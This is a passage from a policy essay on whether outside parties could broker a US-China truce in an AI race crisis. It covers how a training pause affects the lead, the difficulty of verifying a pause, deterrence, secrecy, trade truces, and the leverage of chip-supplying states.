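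A truce that also paused advanced training would ease that fear, but it could change which country was ahead, because the gap between them may be only a few months. Leading Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

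Suppose the United States leads by four months and agrees to a four-month pause. For simplicity, assume that a month of work produces the same amount of progress in both countries.

| What happens | American lead after the pause |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop training | 4 months |
| The United States stops; China secretly continues at half speed | 2 months |
| Only the United States stops | None |
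| Both stop, but sabotage had already cost the United States 3 months | 1 month |

Even if both sides complied fully, the United States would object to the truce because it would lock in what the saboteur had gained. It might demand time to repair the damage before the pause began. China, if it was innocent, would see this as asking it to let its rival pull further ahead. A mediator that only asked both sides to stop would therefore favour one of them, whatever its intentions.

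The true gap could be larger or smaller than four months. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and either country may have stronger models that it has not released. A lead in months is also a poor measure of how much more powerful the leader's AI would be. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that faster progress during an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If so, each month of a truce would matter much more, and both sides would have a stronger reason to cheat.

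Verifying a pause in training would be difficult. Outsiders can detect large data centres by their power use and heat, but someone would have to look inside to find out whether a centre was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that governments would resist such inspections because inspectors could learn a company's algorithms, its training data and how it uses its systems, which might also reveal military weaknesses. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are closely intertwined as well as hard to tell apart.

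A third party could reduce the problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying. It would need technical experts, access to both countries' most valuable secrets, and both governments' trust that it would not leak or steal them. Both governments might trust Switzerland, but it might lack the experts, and China might not trust an American ally that had them.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technical tools, such as ways to verify chip locations and AI systems that assist with inspections. They call early work on these methods promising, and expect states to invest in them only once the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to. Arnold objects that some of the tools may not be ready in time. In a crisis lasting days, negotiators could use only equipment and procedures that both sides had already tested.

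The parties would also need to bind people who had not taken part in the negotiations. The American government would have to order private companies to stop their most valuable work, probably without telling them everything it knew. If a company challenged the order in court or quietly continued the work, China could reasonably blame Washington.

### Reasons to stop without a mediator

Fear of nuclear war could provide much of the restraint that American pressure provided in South Asia. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or build a perfect defence against them. The rival could still respond to any intolerable threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. American and Chinese leaders would understand this without an outsider's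 help.

Fearon's argument also implies a weaker motive for sabotage, because losing the race would be less frightening if a rival with superintelligence could not conquer a nuclear power. But Mueller warns that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. He also thinks deterrence works best against large wars, while governments may see limited or deniable attacks as safe. Fear of nuclear war is therefore a good reason to expect the two countries to stop before missile strikes, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid the cyberattacks that could lead to those strikes.

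Secrecy can obstruct a settlement, but it can also help leaders back down. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because they feared that the public would demand a wider war. More recently, the malicious software Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran acknowledged only limited damage, and the suspected attackers, the United States and Israel, did not officially admit responsibility. No open war followed at the time.

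In the hypothetical clash, the president could likewise keep the intrusion secret, warn Beijing privately and avoid the last three steps. But a large company would have to explain a failed project to its staff, investors and perhaps customers, so the secret might not last. Secrecy also works only if the victim can bear the damage. If American leaders thought the attack had deprived them of a decisive lead, they might retaliate even without public pressure.

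Trade gives both governments another reason to stop. In 2025 they twice agreed to a trade truce without an outside government having to threaten either of them. In April the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100 per cent, and in May they met in Geneva and cut most of these tariffs for 90 days. They escalated again in the autumn, when China announced tighter controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and then agreed to another truce.

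A fight over AI would be harder to settle this way. A government can restore a tariff overnight if the other side breaks a deal, but it may not be able to regain a lost lead in AI. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation, in which a state may start a disastrous war if it thinks peace will be worse. But China may not see the AI race this way. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not think they are approaching a decisive defeat. If that remains true, China would have much less reason to attack.

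### The countries that supply the chips

A few outside states have some leverage over AI compute. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, South Korean companies make much of the high-speed memory used with them, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chain as so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

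These countries could jointly threaten to stop supplying whichever side refused a truce, but the threat would be hard to use against either. China already does without the most advanced Dutch machines and many of the best chips, so the suppliers have less left to withhold from it. The United States still depends heavily on them, but they would be very reluctant to cut it off during a confrontation with China, because Japan and South Korea are American allies, the Netherlands is in NATO, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and support.

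China could also retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left carmakers short of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months. Taiwan would be in an even weaker position, because China claims it as its own territory and would not accept it as a mediator.

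Halting supplies would also work too slowly. A data centre can keep running on the chips it has, so an embargo would limit what a country could build later but would not stop an imminent missile strike. It could matter more in a long clash. Suppliers might also offer China more equipment as a reward for observing a truce, if Washington agreed.

Chip-making countries could be more useful as sources of information. Their companies know how many machines, chips and memory units they have delivered, and often to whom. During a long truce, these countries could use delivery records to help estimate how much new computing power each side was adding, without entering a data centre. Smuggling and China's own production would leave gaps, and the records cannot show how a chip is being used. But they would give each government some evidence that did not come from its rival.
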